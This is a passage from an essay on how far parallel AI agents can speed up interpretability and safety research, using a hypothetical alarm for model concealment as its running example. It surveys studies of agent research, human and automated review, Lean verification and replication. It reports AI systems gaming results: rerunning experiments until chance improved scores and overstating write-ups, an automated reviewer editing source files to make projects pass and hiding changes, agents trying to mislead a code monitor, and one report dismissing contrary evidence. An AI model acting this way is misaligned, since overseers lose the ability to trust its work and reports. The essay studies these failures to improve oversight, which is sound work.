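Giving the agents more tools wouldn't correct all their mistakes, though. In one attempt at the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same text in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose a feature that was stronger on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that was strongly active on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

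Claude Opus 5 was more careful when looking for a feature about cats. It tested one promising candidate on the phrases "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter" and rejected it because the feature was active on both, so it was detecting the letters rather than the animal. The concealment claim needs the same kind of check, with texts that discuss secrecy without hiding anything.

Testing more features didn't reliably lead to better choices. Kimi K3 tested an average of 32 features per task and Claude Opus 5 tested 80, but their overall scores were almost equal. Gemini 3.8 Flash tested 67 features, using more texts than either, and scored only 59.57. A simple automatic check might help more than adding another hundred agents. For example, a program could have rejected the Portuguese feature because it was more active on English than on Portuguese.

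### Research questions without a score

Agents do much worse when nobody can give them a reliable score after each attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas of language models and the other on detecting when a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission.

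Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate GPU budget. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents tended to give up on good ideas after weak tests. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The one studying tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signals existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

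A similar mistake could lead the concealment team to abandon a useful feature. Suppose a small experiment has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect. An agent that drops the idea after one failure will miss the effect 60% of the time. If ten agents run independent experiments, all ten will miss it only 0.6% of the time. But agents based on the same model may choose the same unsuitable test, so their errors wouldn't be independent. Requiring a minimum sample size before any agent can reject a hypothesis would be a more dependable safeguard.

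Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw much the same failure.

#### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI gave newer models a goal that was easier to score but still required invention. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with those of a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

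GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for the extra training time its method needed. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were. The researchers therefore had to check every result, and running more agents would have given human reviewers more to check.

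Newer models that already knew about the human technique still didn't match it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement it, then gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. The agents in the August study did succeed, but their experiments were much shorter and they could combine many small improvements.

The AI company Prime Intellect also found large differences between models when it had agents search for more efficient ways to train a small language model. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how well they interpreted noisy results. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others, but no agent found a fundamentally new method. Using a better model may therefore save more time than running more copies of a weaker one.

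The concealment project contains both kinds of work. Agents can measure the alarm's error rate on a fixed testbed and get a clear score each time. But no score shows whether the testbed contains the kinds of concealment that matter, or whether a disappointing result means the whole approach is wrong. The team can save rounds by settling these questions as far as possible before launching a large search, and by deciding in advance which results would be reason to stop.

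### Agents at work inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar difference between carrying out experiments and choosing them. In one recurring test, Claude has to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could make the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

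The evidence on choosing experiments is weaker. Anthropic looked at 129 research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what it would have done at that point. A judge that could see how the session turned out preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, the result doesn't mean that Claude usually makes better decisions than researchers.

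In another experiment from April, agents worked on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. In about a week, two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance that this kind of supervision normally loses. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

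These experiments all had a fixed goal, whereas Anthropic's figures for its wider research cover many kinds of task. Claude led about 26% of that work in August, which means roughly that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and used Claude models to judge how automated each one was, so the figures also depend on the accuracy of those judgements.

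Anthropic's overall progress has accelerated much less than its fastest experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes the conclusions hard for outsiders to check.

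### From toy models to real ones

When experiments became slower, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun changed an estimate of how much agents could help. Braun was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights into simpler parts. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, Braun describes spending most of the time training toy models with many different settings, studying the results, then trying more settings or changing the training method.

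Braun estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, even without better AI models, could make this research three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Many agents would each run a few rounds, and people would review a selection of the results and suggest new directions. Two months later, Braun lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three. The results were also harder to interpret, and the researchers had to think more carefully about what to try next.

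A simple calculation with invented times shows how these changes could produce such a large drop:

| Time per round | Toy model | Real model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the experiment | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Routine setup and analysis | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Thinking by a researcher | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Total without agents | 6.5 hours | 11 hours |
| Total if agents do the routine work in 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6.5 hours |
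| Speedup | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The agents save 4.5 hours per round in both cases, but a round on the real model includes more time that they can't save. Even if the routine work took no time, the speedup there would be only 1.8x.

Braun's figures are one researcher's estimates, and they concern work that Braun considered more conceptual than most safety research, so agents might save more time elsewhere. But one reader replied that even the routine parts of research aren't easy to hand over to agents.

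The concealment team must use a real frontier model, but many of its experiments require no training. Measuring or steering a feature on a few hundred short prompts can take minutes. Experiments take much longer when a new hypothesis requires a new model organism, or when the model conceals something only near the end of a long task. If a round without training takes 2.5 hours, agents can finish ten in just over a day. If making and checking a new organism takes four days, three rounds that each need one take at least 12 days.

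## Human review of claims

With 20 agents, the 120 experiments on the concealment feature would take 15 hours. A company that wants to base an alarm on the results also needs people to check them. At two hours per experiment, three reviewers each spending 20 hours a week on this would need four weeks. Adding agents can't shorten the review, and would lengthen it if they produced more results to check.

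### What a reviewer checks

A reviewer must check whether the code did what the report says, whether the experiment could have failed, whether a simpler explanation fits the results, and whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) looked for problems like these in 30 interpretability projects, 20 done by AI agents and 10 by people. Many of the projects studied circuits, which are sets of model components that together perform a task.

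Reports often didn't match the code. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for how well its circuit worked, but didn't say that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so the shortcut didn't inflate the result, but nobody could have discovered it by reading the report. People made similar mistakes. One published paper described two sets of experiments that had no code in its repository.

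Some experiments pass whatever the model does. For example, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Chenhao Tan describes an agent that "validated" its circuit by checking whether each component was on the list it had started with. The concealment team would make the same kind of mistake if it tested its feature only on transcripts that contain concealment, because even a feature that is always active would get a perfect score.

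To rule out simpler explanations, a team needs to run controls and take the results seriously. In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the circuit the agent had identified had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, yet the agent still presented the circuit as important. For the concealment feature, the reviewer would ask whether harmful requests or the topic of secrecy could explain the results, then try to think of explanations the report doesn't mention.

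Conclusions can also be too broad. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a known circuit, although it had measured the circuit's performance at −4.2%. Another gave a neuron a score of +0.13 for its role in multilingual tasks in general, based on translation alone. If the concealment team has tested only short conversations in English, a reviewer might allow the claim that the feature detects withheld facts in such conversations, but not the claim that it detects concealment.

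### The review queue

The time that review takes depends on the number of claims n, the hours per claim t, the number of reviewers k, and the hours h that each reviewer has per week:

weeks = n·t / (k·h)

In the August study of automated researchers, one two-day search covered about 150 methods. Suppose a search of similar size produces 150 claims about features. If each claim takes two hours to review, the three reviewers need 300 hours in total, which takes them five weeks. If a quarter of the claims in each round fail and come back with corrections, the reviewers do 200 reviews in total and need 6.7 weeks.

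Checking a random 15 claims would take only half a week. But if 8 of the 150 are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

C(142, 15) / C(150, 15) ≈ 0.42

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong claim, the reviewers would have to check 46, which takes a week and a half. On average they would find two or three of the eight and leave the rest in place.

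A small sample is more useful for checking whether errors are common. If 40 of the 150 claims were wrong, a sample of 15 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The team could then send the whole batch back without spending five weeks on it.

Reviewers can also reasonably choose claims by how much depends on them. If the alarm uses one feature supported by ten experiments, the three reviewers can check those experiments in a third of a week. They would also need to know how many features the agents tried and rejected, since the best of 150 candidates will look better than it is.

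Three reviewers can handle 30 claims a week. If agents keep submitting 40, the backlog grows by ten every week. Even below 30, delays can be long, because claims arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times), the average claim gets a decision in less than a day at 20 claims a week, about two days at 27, and about a week at 29. Keeping reviewers almost fully occupied therefore makes every project wait longer.

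Hiring more reviewers helps, since six would clear the 150 claims in two and a half weeks. But each new round of experiments still has to wait for at least one review if its design depends on the reviewer's decision. Qualified reviewers may be hard to find, because the rest of the field needs them too. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025.

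### Automated reviewers

Chenhao Tan argues that by 2025 the bottleneck in automated interpretability had shifted from running experiments to "reviewing and trusting" the agents that ran them. Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because many experiments need only a model and some compute, and researchers can test causal claims directly. This describes work on small models well. On a frontier model, limited access to chips and long runs can also delay experiments, so a team may have to wait for both compute and review.

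Bai and colleagues, who include Tan, built an automated reviewer called MechEvalAgent. It requires each project to supply its plan, code, data, a walkthrough of the code and a final report. Separate agents then check different things:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan, and whether the results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether an agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
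- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

The agents answer yes-or-no checklists. Each evaluation runs three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time. To test the system, three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklists, with one person assigned to each project. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for projects by people. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by agents and about an hour for those by people.

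| Problems in the 30 projects | MechEvalAgent found them | MechEvalAgent missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer found them | 67 | 20 |
| Human reviewer missed them | 51 | Unknown |

Ecologists use a similar table to estimate the size of an animal population from two surveys. If the people and MechEvalAgent missed problems independently, the same method puts the number of problems both missed at about 20 × 51 / 67, or 15. If they tended to miss the same problems, the number would be higher. The estimate also assumes that every reported problem was real, and some of the disagreements came from different readings of the checklist. Still, the table suggests that a single human reviewer is far from reliable, since the people found only 87 of the 138 known problems.

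Most of the additional problems that MechEvalAgent found concerned reproducibility and generalisability, which are slow for people to check. The full system agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of checklist items, but versions that could only read the report, or could read the code without running it, agreed on about 45% on average. This is a good reason not to rely on a language model that reviews only the written report.

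Running the code can also protect a project from unfair criticism. A human reviewer objected that one agent had switched to GPT-2 Medium without justification, but the code switched models only if the original failed to load.

The 20 problems that only people found mostly required judgement about interpretation and scope, such as noticing that the +0.13 came from a single task. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to make the project pass, though its instructions forbade this. It also occasionally ran selected functions instead of the whole code, or changed the copied code without reporting it. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. A company should do the same, and keep the original files where no reviewing agent can write to them.

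Tan also acknowledges that nobody knows how to evaluate an automated reviewer. Comparing its judgments with people's, as Bai and colleagues did, works only to the extent that the people are right.

### When the expert's answer is doubtful

The same difficulty affects tests of agents that explain model internals. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could reproduce explanations that experts had published. They chose six circuit-analysis tasks, each with 8 to 64 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. In one task, used with two models, the model reads a sentence about two people and must name the one who receives something.

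The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the components in the circuit. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and repeated this until it settled on a description, which took 4.5 rounds on average. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged which of the experts' explanations each description matched.

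The agent didn't consistently match the experts, but its results looked competitive. A simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one attempt did about as well. Haklay and colleagues then found three problems with the comparison.

The experts' answers weren't always right. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent graded against the experts' label would have lost marks for a more accurate description.

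The comparison also scored only the final description, not how each system reached it. This is why the two systems got similar scores, even though the agent often wrote new prompts to test whether a hypothesis held in other situations and the one-attempt system couldn't test anything. For a safety claim, a reviewer should have much more confidence in a description that survived several attempts to disprove it than in the same description from an agent that guessed.

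Finally, the agent may have memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the naming task without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the task. Memorisation would have been easy to overlook in Claude's analysis, which didn't mention recognising the task and mostly didn't use the published terms.

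To see how much memory mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence and not only its memory. Accuracy barely changed at lower values, which could mean either that memory was helping or that Claude could still recognise the pattern through the noise.

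Memorisation is a less serious problem for the concealment claim because a new checkpoint has no published answers. But an agent that has read many papers about deception features could still imitate a convincing result. The team could run a similar test by giving the agent shuffled activations and checking that it no longer reports a concealment feature.

#### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights shouldn't change the model's output much. One part of a head's weights (KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each part separately and measure how far the model's predictions for the next token move:

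distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They calculate the distance for every pair of heads over 40 examples. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), is close to 1 if the head clearly belongs in its group and negative if it would fit better elsewhere. The averages were:

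| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming task, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Naming task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent's groups beat random ones on every task but never matched the experts' on average. In four of the five tasks, groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the experts. The exception was Pythia-160M, the source of one of the disputed expert labels.

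The measure takes little computation and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so agents could use it to choose between repeated runs. But it tests only whether the grouping makes sense. An agent could group four heads correctly and describe them all wrongly without changing the score. The concealment team could similarly check whether two features are interchangeable, but a person would still have to decide whether either represents concealment. Haklay and colleagues call their measure a proof of concept.

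### Errors that reviewers share

More reviewing time helps if reviewers make different mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers in alignment research often make the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, are mainly concerned with whether AI agents can safely do the research needed to align much more capable systems.

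A crisp task has a clear standard of success, such as whether a program runs. Fuzzy tasks lack one, though people can still be good at them, as they are at recognising a bus in a photograph. The dangerous cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, even though they had no good evidence for it. Asking more physicists wouldn't have corrected the error, because that took new experiments and a new theory.

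A simple model shows why extra reviewers stop helping. Suppose each reviewer independently overlooks an error with probability p, but a share s of errors fall into a blind spot common to all of them. The chance that k reviewers all miss an error is

P(miss) = s + (1 − s)·pᵏ

If all reviewers miss the same 10% of errors (s = 0.1) and each independently misses 20% of the rest (p = 0.2), one reviewer misses 28% of errors, two miss 13.6%, and three miss 10.7%. Adding more reviewers can't bring this below 10%. The values are invented, but they show that once a team has tripled its reviewing hours, nearly all the remaining errors are ones that no extra reviewer would catch.

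Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in agents' research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human researcher would make them. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model taking it by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Because agents can produce so much work, reviewers may also feel pressure to check it quickly.

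Combining the results is another source of error. Ten papers that support the same conclusion can all be wrong if they depend on the same mistaken assumption. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. In the concealment project, ten experiments might all use model organisms whose secrets come from the same kind of training data. Each experiment's result could be correct, and the feature could still fail on a secret the model had learned to keep in some other way.

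The argument is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers share a blind spot, and s might be much smaller for a narrow claim about one feature than for a judgement that a whole system is safe. Some of the validation is crisp, such as counting false alarms on a fixed set of transcripts. But whether the testbed represents natural concealment is a fuzzy question, and the team may not learn that its answer was wrong until the alarm misses something.

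A team can estimate how often its reviewers miss errors by adding claims with deliberate errors to the review queue. If the reviewers catch only 14 of 20, the team knows not to treat their approval as conclusive. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with AI help. Planted errors include only the kinds someone has thought of, so reviewers may miss a larger share of real errors.

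They also discuss ways to improve judgement directly, such as training reviewers or using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and then revise their answers over several rounds, but they doubt that this will be enough. Methods that break a hard question into easier ones, such as a debate between two AI systems with a human judge, still leave some questions that require judgement. Researchers also don't yet have a good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

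### Reviewing plans and monitoring code

Companies can't wait for a complete answer to this, but some changes to the process would help in the meantime. Reviewing plans before the experiments start would probably save the most calendar time.

In a registered report, researchers write down the hypothesis, the controls and the result that would count against the hypothesis, and reviewers approve this plan before anyone collects data. MechEvalAgent compares an agent's plan with its code for a related purpose. The comparison can reveal when the agent has replaced the intended method, without saying so, with one that gives a better result. The code did not match the plan in 23.3% of the projects Bai and colleagues checked this way.

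The concealment team could write and review most of its plans before the checkpoint arrives. If the 150 claims come from ten kinds of experiment, reviewing one plan for each kind at four hours per plan takes 40 hours, none of it on the critical path. Automated reviewers could then rerun the code. If people spend half an hour on each result, the review after the experiments takes 75 hours, or one and a quarter weeks instead of five. These times are guesses, and surprising results would still need new plans and another round of review. The saving also depends on reviewers examining the results, which they may stop doing if they come to trust the plan and the automated check.

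A code monitor like the one in the August study can stop a bad experiment before it uses chips or reaches a reviewer. But agents sometimes tried to mislead that monitor, so the team should treat a monitor's approval as evidence rather than proof. Using different models for monitoring and research would also help, because they would be less likely to miss the same problems. Bai and colleagues used only Claude Code and suggest combining several models in future.

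These measures address the shortage of reviewing hours well, but they do less to address the problem Bowkis and colleagues raise. If nobody thinks of harmful requests as an alternative explanation, the reviewers will approve a plan without that control, the monitor will confirm that the code follows the plan, and the automated reviewer will reproduce the result. Early review does give outsiders a chance to object while the experiment is still easy to change.

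### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics should be the best case for automated checking, because a program can verify a proof completely. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Even at eight hours per manuscript, one mathematician working full-time would need about three years to check them all by hand.

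About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs so that a computer can check every step. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew the next day had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. This is a small example of correlated errors, since a reader who treated the papers as independent results would have been wrong about all three.

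Lean removes the need for a person to check each step of a proof, but someone still has to check what statement was proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. An expert would notice this immediately, but other statements depend on much longer definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library.

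Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, the code proved one of the paper's corollaries instead of its main theorem. Lean had checked these proofs correctly, but a reader who saw only that a paper was "checked in Lean" could easily think Lean had checked the main theorem.

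The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem still holds, but anyone who reads the written proof to learn why is reading an argument that no computer has checked. A research agent's report can differ from the agent's code in the same way.

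A committee of five physicists and mathematicians checked OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, a theory of particle physics. On 3 November, they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. Two days later, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that they would have to leave the 1,147 pages of written proof until later.

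By 25 November, the committee had finished reviewing the first submission. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, so the hard question was whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, and the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. It released the remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

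DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read it, criticised it and built on it, and that OpenAI's release took attention that mathematicians can't spare. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI also called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

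Before a company switches on an alarm based on a claim, its reviewers need to understand the claim well enough to see where it might fail, even if the wider field hasn't absorbed it yet. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the post for Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified, but describes this as basically an appeal to authority. A reviewer who approves a claim because MechEvalAgent passed it is also relying on authority, and MechEvalAgent is much less reliable than Lean.

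### Why interpretability has no proof checker

Lean can check a proof because the theorem has an exact statement and the rules of logic determine whether each step is valid. The claim that a feature is active when the model conceals something has neither an exact statement nor rules like these. People have to decide whether "conceals" applies to a particular conversation, and reasonable people may disagree about a vague answer or a tactful omission. Haklay and colleagues point out a further problem, which is that two equally valid explanations of a model component can describe it at different levels of detail.

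The claim also covers far more cases than anyone can test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A program might check every input to a very small network, or researchers might prove a result that covers all of them, but for a frontier model the team has to test a sample and judge whether the alarm will face similar cases. Even a million successful tests don't rule out failure on a kind of concealment missing from the sample.

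Computers can still check parts of the claim. A program can confirm that the reported error rate follows from the recorded activations, that the steering experiment included random directions, and that nobody changed the alarm's threshold after seeing the test results. Agents can run all these checks in parallel.

Even if researchers proved a theorem about when the feature's strength exceeds some number, someone would still have to decide whether the theorem's conditions amount to concealment. The Yang–Mills committee could compare OpenAI's formal statement with definitions that were already standard in physics and mathematics. Concealment has no standard definition, so the concealment team's reviewers have to judge the definition as well as the evidence. But they can settle the definition before the checkpoint arrives.

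## Replicating the result

Once review has settled the wording of the concealment claim, other people or other agents can try to reproduce it. They can do so in four ways:

| Kind of replication | What it can catch | What it can miss | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Missing files, unreported choices, numbers that don't match the report | Mistakes in the code or the design | Hours |
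| Retrain with new random seeds | Results that depend on one lucky training run | Mistakes common to every run | About one training run |
| Test another model | Quirks of a single model | Mistakes in the shared method | Days to weeks |
| Start from the claim alone | Assumptions of the original team | Assumptions of the whole field | Weeks to months |

The times are rough estimates for a team with enough chips. Reruns and new seeds can run almost entirely in parallel. The other two kinds usually involve building new tools and often waiting for someone's permission.

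### Rerunning the code

A team replicating the result already has the full list of 120 experiments, so it doesn't have to run them in six successive rounds. Each experiment takes two hours on eight GPUs, so all 120 finish in two hours on 960 GPUs, or in 48 hours on 40.

Agents can help by fixing problems as they arise. More than 90% of the 30 interpretability projects that Bai and colleagues examined had at least one reproducibility failure. Many of these failures were mundane, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and research agents often fixed them a few steps later. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the conclusions were wrong.

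Replication is much harder without the original code. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched all 72. With the methods and results but no code, Codex matched 39% exactly and Claude Code less than 1%. The published study hadn't mentioned some small choices, such as how to treat a value that meant "no answer" in the income data.

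Even so, when the agents had a description of the statistical model, they got the right sign and significance more than 91% of the time. Rerunning the code checks the exact numbers but repeats any mistake in the code. Rebuilding the analysis from a description tests whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices, which for the alarm would include the threshold and how to combine the feature's strength across tokens.

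### Training again with new seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If the concealment feature is among the other 70%, a second team could follow the same procedure with a different seed and never find it.

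Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the small model GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%, but most features turned up in either nearly every run or almost none. The models and dictionary sizes were different, so the higher figure doesn't show that SAEs have become more stable.

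Removing an unstable feature damaged the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a stable one, and unstable features more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. This is weak evidence that a feature that responds to concealment would be stable. But unstable features were also active less often, and concealment is rare, so the team would still have to test whether its own feature is stable.

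If the team trains ten more dictionaries and the feature appears in all ten, the team can be 95% confident that the feature's chance of reappearing is at least 74%. In the earlier example, training a million-feature dictionary took 11 hours on 32 GPUs. Training ten more would take the same 11 hours on 320 GPUs, and all ten could use the same stored activations.

If the feature doesn't reappear, the concealment signal may still be there. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, but each SAE divided it differently. The team could check whether a combination of features in the new dictionary detects the same cases. However, the region's effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole space, so finding a feature inside it is weak evidence that the feature is real.

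#### What ConSDL gains and costs

Training methods can also make dictionaries more consistent. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) introduced Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL) in *Beyond SAEs*. Instead of using an encoder, ConSDL searches for the few features, and their strengths, that best rebuild each activation vector, then updates the dictionary.

Choi and colleagues matched features between runs and measured how similar their directions and strengths were. They compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on four small language and vision models:

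| Agreement between seeds | ConSDL | Gain over the average SAE | Gain over the best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature directions (cosine similarity) | 0.84 | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Feature strengths (correlation) | 0.78 | 35.9% | 13.3% |

The gain in directions is close to zero when compared with the best alternative, but that alternative did much worse on strengths. The 13.3% is probably the most relevant figure because an alarm depends on strengths. Features that are consistent across seeds could still all be wrong, though on synthetic data the methods that agreed more across seeds also tended to recover the planted features better.

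ConSDL took about 8 to 12 times as long to train per token as standard ReLU and TopK SAEs, not counting the time to run the model being studied. If a factor of ten held for the million-feature dictionary, training would take four and a half days instead of 11 hours. More chips could share the tokens in each batch, but every training step includes 35 rounds of adjustment that have to run in order. Training ten standard dictionaries with different seeds would take about as much computing as training one ConSDL dictionary, but with enough chips they would finish much sooner.

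Nobody has yet shown that ConSDL's advantage holds for models with billions of parameters, so for now the concealment team would do better to train several ordinary SAEs. Combining them with a method from Gerasimov and colleagues would add only one short serial step. The method pools the features from several runs, removes near-duplicates, and uses the features that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one.

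### Why a hundred agents aren't a hundred replications

A company could also ask a hundred agents to each replicate the claim from scratch. If they all run on the same model, they share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent replications would be.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about research at the organisation Arcadia Impact, describes teams of Claude agents that had to find evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. In two separate runs using different Claude models, the agents discovered that one test suite in a popular evaluation framework had a Claude model written into its code. Both teams then calculated what share of the framework's changes Claude had written and made this their main evidence, though nobody had suggested the idea.

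Other experiments found more variety. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, and the agents disagreed about as much as human teams do. Most of the disagreement came from a few choices of method, and agents that made the same choice got similar results. Agents can therefore use different methods and still share errors in carrying out a method. Listing the important choices once and assigning agents to each would be more efficient than waiting for 150 agents to rediscover them.

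The instructions can also be a shared source of error. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported a hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates barely changed. A hundred agents all asked to confirm the concealment claim might do the same.

#### The effective number of checks

Suppose n agents each estimate the alarm's miss rate, and each estimate has a random error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is

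σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

To find how many independent agents would be equally precise, set this equal to σ²/n_eff:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)
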